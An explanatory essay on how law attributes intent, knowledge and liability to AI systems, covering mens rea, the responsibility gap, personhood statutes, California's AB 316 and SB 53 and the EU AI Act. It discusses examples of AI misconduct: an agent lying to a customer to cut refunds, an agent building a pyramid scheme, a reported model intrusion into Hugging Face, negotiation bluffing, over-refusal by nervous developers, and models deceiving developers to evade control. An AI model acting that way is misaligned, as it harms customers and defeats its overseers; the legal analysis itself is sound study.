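# How the law describes what AI systems intend, know and remember

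## Mental states in law, and what an AI system is made of

Legal responsibility for harm often depends on what somebody had in mind. A driver who hits a pedestrian on purpose commits a more serious crime than one who wasn't looking, even if the injuries are identical. Lawyers describe such differences with terms such as intent, knowledge, recklessness and notice, which courts developed for people and later extended to companies. Legislators, judges and regulators now have to decide how far these terms fit AI systems, which write messages, search records and run other programs, often without a person approving each step.

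There are roughly two ways to describe what an AI system does. A mechanistic description refers to inputs, parameters, outputs and design, and uses no mental words, as in "the program produced a false statement". An agentive description treats the system as an actor that aims, knows, decides or deceives, as in "the program lied". The choice affects what people have to prove. A prosecutor enforcing a ban on systems that "deceive" may need evidence of something close to a motive, while the evidence under a ban on releasing badly tested systems will mostly be test records.

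### Four levels of fault, and none

Mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind", is the mental state that an offence requires. The usual American reference is the 1962 *Model Penal Code*, a template for state legislatures. It has no legal force of its own, but many states have drawn on its definitions and the Supreme Court quotes them. The code defines four levels of mens rea, and hitting a pedestrian with a car can illustrate them all. Three of the examples below come from the opinions in *Borden v. United States* (2021, available on FindLaw), a Supreme Court case about whether reckless assault counts as a "violent felony" under a federal sentencing law.

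A person acts purposely when causing the result is his "conscious object". Justice Elena Kagan's example is a driver who steers straight at a neighbour he hates, wanting to hit him. A person acts knowingly when he is aware that the result is practically certain, whether or not he wants it. Kagan's example is a getaway driver who sees a pedestrian in his path and drives on, though he would prefer a clear road. A person acts recklessly when he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting, described someone who drives through a neighbourhood at 80 miles an hour and hits a child. That driver did not want the collision or think it certain, but he knew the danger and went ahead. Negligence does not require awareness of the risk. A driver who fiddles with the radio as he rolls over a crossing, never thinking that somebody might be on it, is negligent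 if he should have seen the risk and his failure to see it was a gross departure from reasonable care.

Proof of a higher level also satisfies a lower one, so a prosecutor who needs only recklessness can instead prove knowledge or purpose. Where a statute names no level, the code requires at least recklessness. This matters for AI because the top three levels all refer to something in a mind: an aim, an awareness or a conscious disregard. Recklessness also includes an objective standard, because the disregard must be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. Only negligence requires no awareness of the risk. The code also defines an "act" as a bodily movement, which software cannot perform.

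Some offences impose strict liability, which requires no mental state as to the harm or the forbidden result. Open Casebook's *Mens Rea*, a criminal law casebook, gives the example of traffic violations, where the driver must have chosen to drive but nobody has to show that he knew he was speeding. The *Model Penal Code* calls this absolute liability and, outside minor violations, accepts it only where the legislature's purpose to impose it "plainly appears".

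### Knowing, and having reason to know

Legal rules use the word "knowledge" in more than one sense. A person has actual knowledge of a fact when he is aware of it. He has constructive knowledge when the law treats him as knowing the fact because he should have known it. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Intel v. Sulyma* (2020), a case about employee benefits. The Court held that where a statute uses the term "actual knowledge", it is not enough that a reasonably diligent person would have learned the information.

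Suppose a garage emails a driver that his brakes are failing. If he reads the email, he has actual knowledge. If it sits unopened for a month, he may have constructive knowledge. If he sees the subject line, guesses the rest and deliberately doesn't open the email, lawyers call this wilful blindness, and courts may treat it as knowledge. The *Model Penal Code* uses a different test with a similar result. It treats awareness of a "high probability" that a fact exists as knowledge, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist.

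Drafters can also avoid the word "knows". The New York State Senate's *Notice; Knowledge* (2014), a section of the state's commercial code, reserves "knows" for actual knowledge and uses "notice" for a wider category. A person has notice of a fact if he knows it, has received a notification of it, or has reason to know it from other facts he knows. A letter duly delivered to his place of business counts as received even if he never opens it. For an organisation, notice also depends on whether reasonable internal routines would have brought the information to the right employee. A company that runs a chatbot may store millions of conversations that no employee has read, so a rule about what it "knows" and a rule about what it "has notice of" could easily lead to different results.

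### Reading minds from conduct

Courts infer what a defendant knew from outward evidence. The Massachusetts jury instruction *Knowledge* (2009) tells jurors that it is "obviously impossible to look directly into a person's mind", and directs them to consider the defendant's actions and words and the surrounding circumstances. Digital records can also provide evidence of knowledge. In a commentary on *Intel v. Sulyma*, Natalya Shnitser noted that the Court left room for proving actual knowledge with data on how people engage with electronic documents.

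The inference has limits. Under the California instruction in Justia's *CALCRIM No. 225. Circumstantial Evidence* (2006), jurors must find that the prosecution has not proved the required mental state if the circumstantial evidence reasonably supports both the conclusion that the defendant had it and the conclusion that the defendant did not. Vermont's model instructions used to include a sentence stating that a person "ordinarily intends the natural and probable consequences" of his voluntary acts. The state's Supreme Court criticised that sentence in 2008. According to the Vermont Legislature's *Mental Elements* (2022), the drafting committee's shortened version omits it, but the committee gave brevity as its reason.

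Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts use legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility, and that it was never a report on inner states. A good example from contract law is *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a man said he had been joking when he agreed to sell his farm. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he meant it. The claim is harder to sustain in criminal law, where jurors use conduct as evidence of a state of mind but must still find the state of mind itself.

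### Legal persons

A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties in its own name, which includes owning property, making contracts, suing and being sued. Human beings and corporations both qualify. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), lists older and stranger examples, including the Roman *universitas* (a corporate body), the Hindu idol, the waqf (an Islamic endowment) and the river. Rajagopalan points out that human officeholders have always acted for these entities, and that a court can find, question, prosecute and replace those people.

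Legal personhood therefore does not imply a mind. A river can hold rights without wanting anything. AI systems, by contrast, act with a high degree of independence but lack legal personhood, as Mukherjee and Chang (2026) observe in *Operational Agency*. A claimant harmed by an AI system needs a human being or a company to sue. Gervais and Nay separate status (whether the system is a legal person) from attribution, a legal rule that treats one actor's conduct or state of mind as another's. They report that several American states already let an AI system operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight, though only the company is then a legal person.

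### Weights, prompts, logs and other places to keep things

The core of a chatbot is a model, a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers engineers call parameters or weights. There may be trillions of them, according to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a practitioner's guide to criminal liability for AI. Training starts with these numbers more or less at random. A program feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The program compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next and calculates an error, or loss:

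L = −log p(correct token)

Say the text runs "the jury found the defendant not" and the next word is "guilty". If the model gave "guilty" a probability of 0.6, the loss is about 0.51; at 0.9 it would be about 0.11. The program then works out, for each weight w, how the loss would change if w rose slightly, and moves w a small step the other way:

w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. Repeating these small adjustments over an enormous quantity of text produces weights that predict well. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on scores for its own attempts, which also changes the weights. What the model learns from any one document is usually spread across many weights and mixed with what it learns from others, although a model can sometimes reproduce a passage nearly word for word.

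In ordinary use the weights stay fixed. When somebody types a question, a program sends the model a prompt: the deployer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the new message. Engineers call this text the context. The model computes probabilities for the next token, and the program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The choice often involves some randomness, which helps explain why the same question can get different answers. The model stores nothing from the exchange afterwards. It seems to follow a conversation because the program resends the earlier messages each time.

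Everything else that people call memory sits outside the model, in ordinary files. A chat log is the company's stored record of a conversation. A saved user memory is a set of short notes about one person, which a program inserts into that person's later prompts. A searchable database holds documents, and a program can find the relevant ones and paste them in. So when a chatbot prints the home address of a woman, call her Ms Ortiz, and someone remarks that "the system remembers" where she lives, the remark could refer to any of these:

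| Where the address is | How it got there | How it reaches the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | It appeared in the training text, perhaps many times | The model produces it as a likely continuation, with no file to look up |
| Prompt | Ms Ortiz typed it ten minutes ago | The program sends the conversation again with each new message |
| Chat log | The company stored last month's conversation | It does not, unless a program copies the log into the prompt; an employee may still be able to read it |
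| Saved memory | A program wrote a note about her to her profile | The program adds the note to her later prompts |
| Searchable database | The deployer connected its customer files | A search finds her file and the program adds it to the prompt |

The address looks the same on the screen in every case, so a court or regulator cannot tell from the answer alone where it came from. The source matters when Ms Ortiz wants the address deleted, because an engineer can delete a note, a log or a database entry, but the weights contain no entry to delete. Once the system has produced the address from its weights, a chat log will contain it too.

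### The agent loop

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. *Law-Following AI*, an article on designing agents to obey the law, mentions agents navigating the internet, dealing with counterparties online and writing software. In a typical design, a fairly simple program runs the model in a loop. The program sends the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a file system or an email account. The model writes text, which may include a reasoning trace (working notes on the way to an answer or action) and then a request in a fixed format, for instance to search the customer files for an order number. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a limit on time or money.

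The model itself produces only text. Whether that text moves money or deletes a file depends on which tools somebody connected and which requests the program carries out without approval. Error messages go back into the context like any other result, so a failed attempt can lead to a different one. Gervais and Nay ran an agent fifty times to build a small web server while introducing faults (missing components, refused permissions and corrupted settings). The agent mostly switched methods instead of repeating a failed command, and it did not change its objective in any of the runs. They describe this as goal persistence, of the kind from which courts infer purpose. This is compatible with an engineer's explanation, which might start with the instruction that stays in the context as errors accumulate.

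### One event, told twice

Imagine a retailer that uses an AI agent to answer complaints. A customer writes that her electric heater smells of burning and asks for her money back. She gets a refusal, keeps using the heater, and it sets fire to her curtains. Here is a mechanistic description:

The retailer's program sent the model a prompt containing the customer's message and an instruction to keep refunds below 2 per cent of sales. The model output a search request. The program ran the search and added the result to the context. The result showed a warranty with five months left and fourteen reports of the same heater overheating. The model then output a message stating that the warranty had expired and that there were no other reports. The program sent the message, and no component compared it with the search result.

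And an agentive one:

> The agent checked the records and learned that the heater was under warranty and that fourteen other buyers had reported overheating. Because it wanted to keep refunds down, it lied to the customer about both.

The first version raises questions about people and design: who wrote the refund instruction, whether anyone tested what the model would output when the instruction conflicted with the records, and whether an automatic check would have caught the false message and at what cost. These questions belong to the law of negligence and defective products. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) takes this approach to defamatory output. It calls a language model "a prediction model that generates text or images upon request" and compares it to a defectively designed product, not to a careless journalist.

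A lawyer given the second version would consider fraud. The lawyer would ask whether the agent knew the statement was false or misread the file, whether the falsehood was a means to an end, and whether a court can attribute the agent's knowledge to the retailer when no employee saw the search result.

The agentive version also leaves out the person who set the refund target. The mechanistic version describes the instruction and the false message without connecting them, although the connection may be the most important fact in the case. The word "wanted" does connect them, and an investigator could test that connection by running the same complaint many times with and without the refund target. If the false statements stopped when the target was removed, that would be some evidence of functional intent, and equally good evidence that the instruction was dangerous to write. Functional intent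 means intent defined by observable goal-directed behaviour, with no claim about consciousness.

The usual defence of words like "wanted" comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) considers how to predict the moves of a chess computer. One can calculate them from its physics (the physical stance) or from its program (the design stance), but for a good machine both are hopeless in practice. The method that works is the intentional stance, which assumes that the computer has certain information and goals and asks which move would be most rational. In 1971, taking this stance did not commit anyone to the view that the computer "really" has beliefs. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) goes further, holding that anything this method predicts reliably and in detail is a believer in the full sense. A lawyer who writes that an agent "wanted" to keep refunds down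 needs only the earlier, weaker claim. That claim is about prediction, and Dennett kept it separate from the question of whether the computer belongs to the community of moral agents.

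## Choosing whose state of mind a rule should ask about

Suppose a legislature hears about the heater fire and decides to forbid retailers from giving customers false safety information through AI systems. If the rule is to depend on knowledge, the drafter has to choose whose knowledge counts. It could be the system's own, that of a person who built or used it, or that of the company. The drafter could also leave knowledge out. Here are four invented drafts, with their consequences for the retailer whose agent denied the fourteen overheating reports:

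| Whose knowledge | Draft rule | What the other side must prove | Who pays | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system's | "An AI system must not knowingly give false safety information." | That the system had something the law counts as knowledge | Nobody, unless another rule passes the bill to a person or company | The retailer and its staff, if no such rule exists |
| A person's | "No person may use an AI system knowing that it will give false safety information." | That a particular employee or engineer knew | That person | Anyone who did not know, which may be everyone |
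| The company's | "No company may knowingly give false safety information through an AI system." | That the company knew, under the courts' rules of attribution | The company | Individual staff, and the company too if only the software had the information |
| Nobody's | "A company is liable if false safety information from its AI system causes harm." | The false statement, the harm and the link between them | The company, however careful it was | Individual staff |

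A rule about the company's knowledge depends on doctrines that courts developed for human employees. A drafter who finds strict liability too harsh can require reasonable care instead, and the customer would then have to show that a careful retailer would have tested the agent or checked its messages.

### The responsibility gap

Criminal law usually requires a person with a guilty mind. This works when someone uses an AI system to do harm, or knows the danger and goes ahead. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) imagines a general who deploys an autonomous weapon even though it has mistaken civilians for combatants before, and the weapon strikes a school. A court can examine the general's state of mind, though it may struggle to classify it because most international crimes require a high degree of fault.

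Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes a case in which the user of an AI agent never wanted a crime. The user tells the agent to "make me lots of money". The agent designs an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people through Fiverr, a website for freelance work, to set up a company and organise meetings. Within weeks the scheme is running, with a fringe religion that the model has generated to inspire followers, and the user is shocked. The agent needs only a means of payment and an account on a hiring site, not a robot body. Krook notes that a platform called RentAHuman already lets AI agents post jobs for people, such as a February 2026 listing for someone to bring a man a Pepsi at the door of a club in Barcelona.

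It is unclear who is guilty of running the pyramid scheme. The user did not intend a crime, and the developer did not foresee the scheme. The freelancers may each have done something that looked harmless, such as booking a room, and their guilt depends on whether they knew what it was for or deliberately avoided finding out. The agent is not a legal person. In 2004, Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap". A machine does harm that its maker could neither predict nor control, so the usual grounds for blaming the maker are missing.

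When someone commits a crime through an unwitting helper, an old doctrine of English law places the blame on whoever had the guilty mind. In *Saunders and Archer*, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and handed the rest to their child, who died. The husband was guilty of murder although he had not handed the child anything, because his wife was an "innocent agent". In the pyramid scheme, the doctrine shifts blame from the freelancers to the AI agent, which the law does not recognise as having a mind.

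Krook works through five scenarios with four parties in each (user, agent, developer and freelancer), which makes twenty outcomes. By his count, the party is clearly liable in one, liable on some condition such as knowledge in ten, and not liable in nine. This count makes the liability gap look larger than it is, because five of the nine concern the AI agent itself, and a true gap opens only when all four parties in the same scenario escape liability.

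The developer's defence also depends on a claim of ignorance, which is getting harder to make. Gervais and Nay argue that a company deploying agents in finance or health care may be consciously taking a risk, even if it cannot predict the particular crime, when it knows from experiments like theirs that agents keep trying to get around obstacles and bluff in negotiations. If the company declines to run the available stress tests, a court might infer wilful blindness. This seems a plausible way to establish recklessness. The argument is much weaker where the offence requires purpose, and weaker still against a user who typed one sentence and knows nothing about how agents behave. Krook would extend strict liability to users and freelancers for risks that are common knowledge, which could be very harsh on the person who booked the room.

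### Objective standards for the people behind the system

Ayres and Balkin would mostly avoid searching for a guilty mind, using two techniques that the law already applies to people. The first is to presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, whatever happened inside it. The second is to measure conduct against an outside standard, as negligence law does. Where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human actor, they would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program acted reasonably. If the law already holds people to a higher standard than reasonableness, they would keep that standard. For example, a company that uses AI to do a fiduciary's job (looking after a client's interests under a duty of loyalty) would still owe the client the highest care.

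Under either technique, a person or company pays any damages, not the program. Under a reasonableness test, a careful company is not liable even if its system does harm, and the victim bears the loss.

Ayres and Balkin's main argument is based on why the law requires subjective fault. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors in online threat cases must prove that the defendant had some subjective awareness of the threat. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, people unsure what counts as a threat might censor themselves. Ayres and Balkin conclude that a program doesn't need this protection, because it has no liberty to protect and doesn't hold back out of fear.

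The developer can be afraid, though, and may train a model to refuse lawful questions about public figures. Ayres and Balkin consider the people who want to hear what the model would have said, but answer that the law does not shield a malicious human defamer merely because listeners might want the speech. That is a fair reply about falsehoods, but it doesn't address the true statements that a nervous developer would also filter out. Ayres and Balkin's two examples, defamation and copyright, are also mainly civil. In a criminal case, an engineer could be convicted for carelessness under the same substitution where the statute now requires purpose, and unlike the program, the engineer has a liberty interest.

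In December 2023, two US senators introduced a bill of roughly this type, the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act. It would have removed the requirement of scienter (guilty knowledge or intent) for certain securities violations involving AI. Defendants would have been strictly liable unless they "took reasonable steps" to prevent the violation. With that exception, the rule looks rather like negligence with the burden of proof on the defendant. The bill expired when the congressional term ended in January 2025.

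### Intent as a way to allocate responsibility

Gervais and Nay think this approach abandons intent too quickly. They would ask whether treating a system's conduct as intentional serves the purpose of a particular rule, since courts already assign intent to corporations, which have no minds. They distinguish status from attribution and add a third layer, governance, which means choosing liability regimes, regulation and insurance to manage the risk and compensate victims.

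They propose five factors for deciding when to treat a system's conduct as intentional: how independently it chose its means, whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting was. A system might meet the threshold in tort but not in criminal law. In the heater case, a court could perhaps use the agent's conduct to support a claim against the retailer even though no employee had seen the reports.

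Only the first two factors bear directly on what the system was aiming at. A system nobody can explain is no more likely to have aimed at harm than a transparent one, and a hospital patient's vulnerability is not evidence about the software's goal. These may be good reasons to make a company pay, but a court could give them openly, without using the word "intent". The word matters because, as Gervais and Nay point out, intentional wrongs in tort bring broader liability, fewer defences and punitive damages.

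They also answer the objection that attribution amounts to personhood. Personhood has consequences across the whole law, whereas attribution applies one doctrine at a time, gives the system no right to own property or sue, and leaves a human or corporate principal liable. This answer depends on finding a principal, which isn't possible in the hardest cases.

### Punishing the system

Random Darknet Shopper was an art project in which a program had $100 in bitcoin to spend each week on an online marketplace. Its purchases, which included Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, were sent to a gallery in Switzerland for display. In 2015 Swiss police seized the program and the purchases. They later returned nearly everything, but not the Ecstasy.

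In that case, the people behind the program were easy to find. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) imagine a variation in which a program that buys supplies for student rooms learns from its users to shop more widely, and then orders Ecstasy in a way its developers could not reasonably have foreseen. They use the term "Hard AI Crimes" for cases in which a machine functionally commits a crime and no identifiable person is criminally at fault.

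Gabriel Hallevy, the best-known supporter of punishing AI, holds that any entity that meets all the elements of an offence can be criminally liable, whether it is a human, a company or an AI. Abbott and Sarch reject the idea, though they see some merit in it. Corporations already face punishment for defective procedures that can't be reduced to one employee's wrongdoing, and punishing AI could deter harm and express public condemnation. Their objections include conceptual confusion, spillover and "rights creep", and they argue that modest changes to the criminal law for people, with potentially wider civil liability, would achieve much the same with less disruption.

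Lagioia and Sartor (2019), in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, raise a separate possibility, that a system's attitude might matter even if only humans face sanctions. They compare two medical robots. One follows the standard protocol, and the patient dies of an allergy the robot didn't know about. The other knows about the allergy and gives the drug in order to kill the patient, perhaps to save the cost of expensive treatment. Lagioia and Sartor regard the second case as a different kind of malfunction that needs a different repair. The first robot needs better information or a narrower job, while the second needs a safeguard against adopting that kind of plan. Without putting the robot on trial, a regulator could order the hospital to reprogram it, and a court could fine the people who contributed to its conduct.

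Sanctions against the robot itself would require it to be a legal person, but only in what Lagioia and Sartor call a "thin" sense: at least one legal rule must assign it duties or rights. The harder problem is finding a sanction that works. Krook observes that if a court bans one instance of an agent, the user can open a new chat or account. If it bans the whole model, it also stops all the instances that did nothing wrong. *'Hard AI Crime'* (Nerantzi and Sartor, 2024) suggests a system of deterrence, separate from criminal law, for agents that weigh possible sanctions when deciding what to do. A trading agent might then avoid manipulating a market because the expected penalty exceeds the profit. But somebody has to build or train the agent to take penalties into account, and a legislature could put the duty on that person instead.

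### Charging the company with the system's intent

A 2026 proposal would have courts examine the AI's intent but penalise the company. It followed OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under the proposal, whoever deploys a model would be liable for its actions as if they were the deployer's own, in both criminal and civil law. Where an offence requires intent, the court would ask whether the AI had it, even if nobody at the company did. The main argument is that the deployer is best placed to prevent harm, and would have more reason to spend money on safeguards and on understanding its models if paperwork could not excuse it.

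One objection to the proposal was that AI systems have no intent, so a rule that depends on it would never apply, and that jurors would be hard to persuade otherwise. A statutory definition of functional intent could meet this objection, but the trial would then be about what counts as a goal. Critics also distinguished compensation from guilt. If a dog bites someone, its owner should pay for the injury, but it would be odd to convict the owner as if he had bitten the person himself. Others asked who the deployer is when a customer runs a model on rented hardware, and warned that developers might publish their weights to shift liability onto others. Some preferred strict liability for the most dangerous uses. One argument for dropping the fault requirement was that negligence rules can discourage a company from testing its models, because a record of known dangers may later become evidence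 against it.

The proposal makes the company's liability depend on the system's intent, which is the hardest fact to prove. If the aim is to make deployers pay for harm, strict liability does that without requiring proof of intent. Asking about the system's intent is probably worthwhile only where the law treats deliberate harm as a different wrong from accidental harm, as it does with fraud.

### Electronic persons, and laws against them

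In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on robotics that suggested a special legal status for robots "in the long run". The most sophisticated autonomous robots could have "the status of electronic persons" and be responsible for repairing the damage they caused. The resolution was a request to the European Commission, without the force of law, and the idea went no further. Thomas Buocz and Iris Eisenberger, cited by Gervais and Nay, attribute its failure to unclear rules about who would bear which rights and duties. Funding would have been part of that problem, because somebody has to supply the money for a robot to pay damages. Legislators would still have had to decide how much to demand from its owner or maker.

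President Javier Milei of Argentina went further in 2026, proposing that AI agents could own and manage corporations and bear responsibility for them. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) quotes an account in which the historian Yuval Noah Harari responds by asking what anyone could do to an entity with no money to lose and no body to lock up. A corporation can hold money, so it has something to lose, but only the humans around it, if there are any, can be imprisoned.

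Some American states have legislated in the opposite direction. Idaho's 2022 statute denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the natural environment. Utah's 2024 statute forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, plants, bodies of water and astronomical objects, among other things. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from becoming legal persons. Laws like these prevent a company from arguing that its chatbot is a separate person with its own debts, but they do not settle who should pay instead. In the pyramid scheme case, the Idaho or Utah statute would establish only that the agent cannot be the defendant.

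### California's bar on blaming the AI

California's legislators dealt with the defence that an AI system is responsible for its own actions. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-fare flight for his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy required him to ask first, and it refused to pay. Before a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill to prohibit this kind of defence, uses the case to illustrate it but concedes that there were no examples of a defendant succeeding with the argument.

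The bill passed its final Assembly vote 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. It covers defendants who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that the plaintiff alleges caused harm. It "shall not be a defense" that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff", and the defendant "may not assert" that it did.

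Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had opposed an earlier version of the bill because they feared that courts would read it to exclude any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or another party's fault. The Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available. The final text preserves "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence about the comparative fault of others.

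In the heater case, the retailer cannot defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own, but the customer still has to prove that the retailer was careless and that its carelessness led to the fire. The retailer may reply that the agent never invented a warranty date in ten thousand test conversations, so nobody could have foreseen the message. The statute allows this as evidence about foreseeability, although it comes very close to the argument the statute forbids. On one workable reading, a defendant may use a system's unpredictability to show that it took reasonable care, but may not present the system as an independent actor whose decision breaks the chain of causation. The section does not make this distinction explicit, so courts will have to decide which arguments are allowed.

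If the customer sues for fraud instead, section 1714.46 gives her no rule for attributing the agent's information to the retailer. In the pyramid scheme, the investors could sue the user. The user could not blame the agent's autonomy, but could argue that no reasonable person would have expected a request for money to lead to a crime. The act would not help a prosecutor, because it concerns civil actions and the responsibility gap that Krook describes is in criminal law.

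AB 316 removes one excuse, which may become more tempting as agents work for longer without supervision. A victim who cannot prove carelessness, knowledge or a defective product is in the same position as before. One of its supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, accurately told the committee that the bill would not make it any easier for plaintiffs to prove their case. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), published by the office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's author, quotes her less modest description of it as a "simple but powerful guardrail".

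## Describing an AI system and its misconduct in a statute

AB 316 did not need to describe what an AI system does wrong, because each plaintiff does that in the complaint. A legislature that wants to ban a kind of behaviour, or make companies report it, has to choose verbs to describe it. Recent statutes and bills describe AI systems as pursuing goals, inferring, perceiving, deceiving and evading. Some of these verbs only determine which software the law covers. Others determine whether a company has broken the law, so someone has to prove that the system did what the verb describes.

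### Systems that infer and perceive

Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 describes an AI system as a machine-based system that, for "explicit or implicit objectives", "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Engineers use "inference" for the routine step of running a trained model on new input, although the word can suggest reasoning. In the Act, "infers" distinguishes AI from software that only follows rules people have written out in full.

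The European Commission published guidelines on this definition in February 2025, along with guidelines on prohibited practices, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The definition guidelines place traditional chess programs outside the Act because they search through moves and score positions by fixed rules. So Dennett's chess computer would probably not be an AI system under EU law, although he thought the best way to predict its moves was to credit it with goals.

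The guidelines also distinguish explicit objectives, which a developer programs into the system, from implicit ones, which an observer can deduce from the system's behaviour or training. Both differ from the intended purpose, which is the use for which a company supplies the system. In the heater case, the intended purpose was to answer complaints, and one explicit objective was to keep refunds below 2 per cent of sales. The definition would be weak support for a litigant's argument that legislators think AI systems have aims of their own, because a spam filter that learned from examples also has objectives in this sense.

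The main American federal definition, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, refers to "human-defined objectives" and describes AI systems as using inputs to "perceive real and virtual environments" and to "abstract such perceptions into models". Despite the word "perceive", nobody has to prove that a system is aware. The phrase "human-defined" could cause more trouble, because a strict reader might exclude a system that pursues an aim no human gave it, which is the kind of system that worries legislators. The better reading is probably that the definition describes a capability, so a system that can work towards human-defined objectives still counts as AI when it does something else.

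Congress has also used a definition that describes AI much more like an agent. The definition in the defence authorisation act for 2019 includes systems "designed to think or act like a human" and software agents that achieve goals through perception, planning and reasoning. Most drafters borrow a definition by cross-reference, and they should check which of the two they are borrowing.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order gives the new term the US Code's existing definition of artificial intelligence. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording.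 An agency can therefore call a product-recommendation program "Super Intelligence" in a press release even though the statute that regulates it uses "artificial intelligence". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using the old term.

The order could still lead to a change in the law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days, until late November, to draft a legal definition. Congress would have to enact it. Until then, the practical danger is that a policy or contract will use "Super Intelligence" without defining it, because most people in the industry use the term for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities.

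### "Purposefully manipulative" techniques

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act prohibits companies and other users from selling, supplying or using an AI system that deploys "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The techniques must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

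Enforcement is easier because either an objective or an effect is enough. An authority can show that customers who talked to a chatbot made worse decisions than those who did not, without proving what anybody wanted. But the word "purposefully" comes earlier in the sentence and still applies. A company could argue that the statute still requires somebody to have chosen a manipulative technique on purpose, even if its effect on behaviour was accidental.

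The Commission addressed this in its second set of guidelines, which are non-binding (Pingen, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, 2025). A later version is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The Commission considers that a technique can be purposefully manipulative if it objectively aims to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. A system may do this even if no human intended it. It might have learned manipulation from many examples in its training data, or because human raters gave manipulative answers high scores. The company also need not have intended the significant harm, according to a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act).

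This turns "purposefully" into something close to functional intent. If the agent in the heater case had misread the file, the customer would still have received false information, but it would be hard to call one misreading a technique. If instead the developer had trained the agent to save money on refunds, and it had learned to deny known defects whenever a customer mentioned safety, the guidelines would probably cover those denials. It would not help the retailer that nobody had asked for them.

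A court could reject the Commission's interpretation and give "purposefully" its ordinary meaning. Legislators could have avoided the problem by deleting the word, but the ban would then have come closer to covering honest mistakes with bad consequences. The ban on subliminal techniques, in the same provision, depends on the mind of the person affected, not on the system's or the company's. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* refers to stimuli that people do not register but that can influence their attitudes or behaviour, which a psychologist can test with standard methods.

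### What companies have to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates developers of frontier models, which it defines as broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

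- Somebody gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Evaluations designed to elicit this behaviour do not count.

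"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's activities will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or resembles one of several serious crimes.

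The description of the third kind of incident is almost mechanistic. An investigator has to establish that nobody could control the model and that someone was hurt as a result, whatever the model's aim. "Evading" is harder to classify. If a configuration error puts a model beyond its developer's control, a careful lawyer might deny that the model evaded anything. The deception clause has the most demanding verb, because it requires evidence that the developer formed a false impression. The word "to" before "subvert" also suggests that the false impression was a means to that end.

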